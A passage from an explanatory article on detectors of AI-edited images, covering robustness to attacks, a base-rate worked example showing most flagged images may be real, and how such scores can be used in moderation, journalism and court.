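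The pictures also differed. Faces resemble each other, which makes small irregularities easier to learn, whereas ImageNet contains all kinds of scenes. On one collection without faces, DIRE with adversarial training correctly classified 57% of ordinary images and 99% of attacked ones. Higher accuracy under attack is a warning sign, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some of their classifiers always gave the same answer on such pictures. Their results show that reconstruction can weaken an attack that isn't designed to counter it. The 2026 figures are the better guide if attackers are expected to know about the reconstruction step.

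### Why most flagged images may be real

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of edited images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. A social network runs it on 10,000 pictures, of which 1 in 100 is edited:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged pictures are edited, or about 16%. In general, the share is

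s · b / (s · b + f · (1 − b))

where s is the share of edited images that the classifier catches, f is the share of real images that it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all images that are edited. If a fact-checker receives only suspicious pictures and half of them are edited, the same classifier is right about 95% of those it flags. With the 39.1% false-positive rate that UnivFD had on phone photographs, fewer than 3% of the flagged pictures on the social network would be edited, even if the classifier caught every edit.

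A second classifier helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If both had the rates in the table and both flagged a picture, the chance that it was edited would rise from 16% to about 78%. But two classifiers that both respond to re-encoding will often make the same mistake.

### Using a score in moderation, journalism and court

A moderator can use the scores to decide which pictures a person should check first. In the example, removing every picture above the threshold would delete five real photographs for every edited one. The company should set the threshold using recent pictures from its own network, after its usual compression, and reset it when phones or editing tools change.

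A high score gives a journalist reason to look for an earlier copy of the picture, ask for the original file and compare other photographs of the scene. An earlier copy of the demonstration photograph without the burning car would be much stronger evidence than any score. A low score doesn't justify publication, because the classifier may not have been trained on images from the editing tool that was used.

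A classifier score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95% chance that the picture is false. In court, an expert would have to show how often the classifier is wrong on similar pictures, with similar compression and from the same editor. Nobody can give that error rate for an unknown editor. Even a correct score doesn't show what the AI changed, and neither does a label that says only that AI was used.

Some newer systems explain their verdicts in words, which may persuade a jury more than a number would. Nguyen and colleagues tested one by removing the region that it cited as evidence. The verdict changed for 77% of the edited images and for 68% of the real photographs that the system had wrongly called edited. The system therefore usually based its verdict on the region it named, even when the verdict was wrong.
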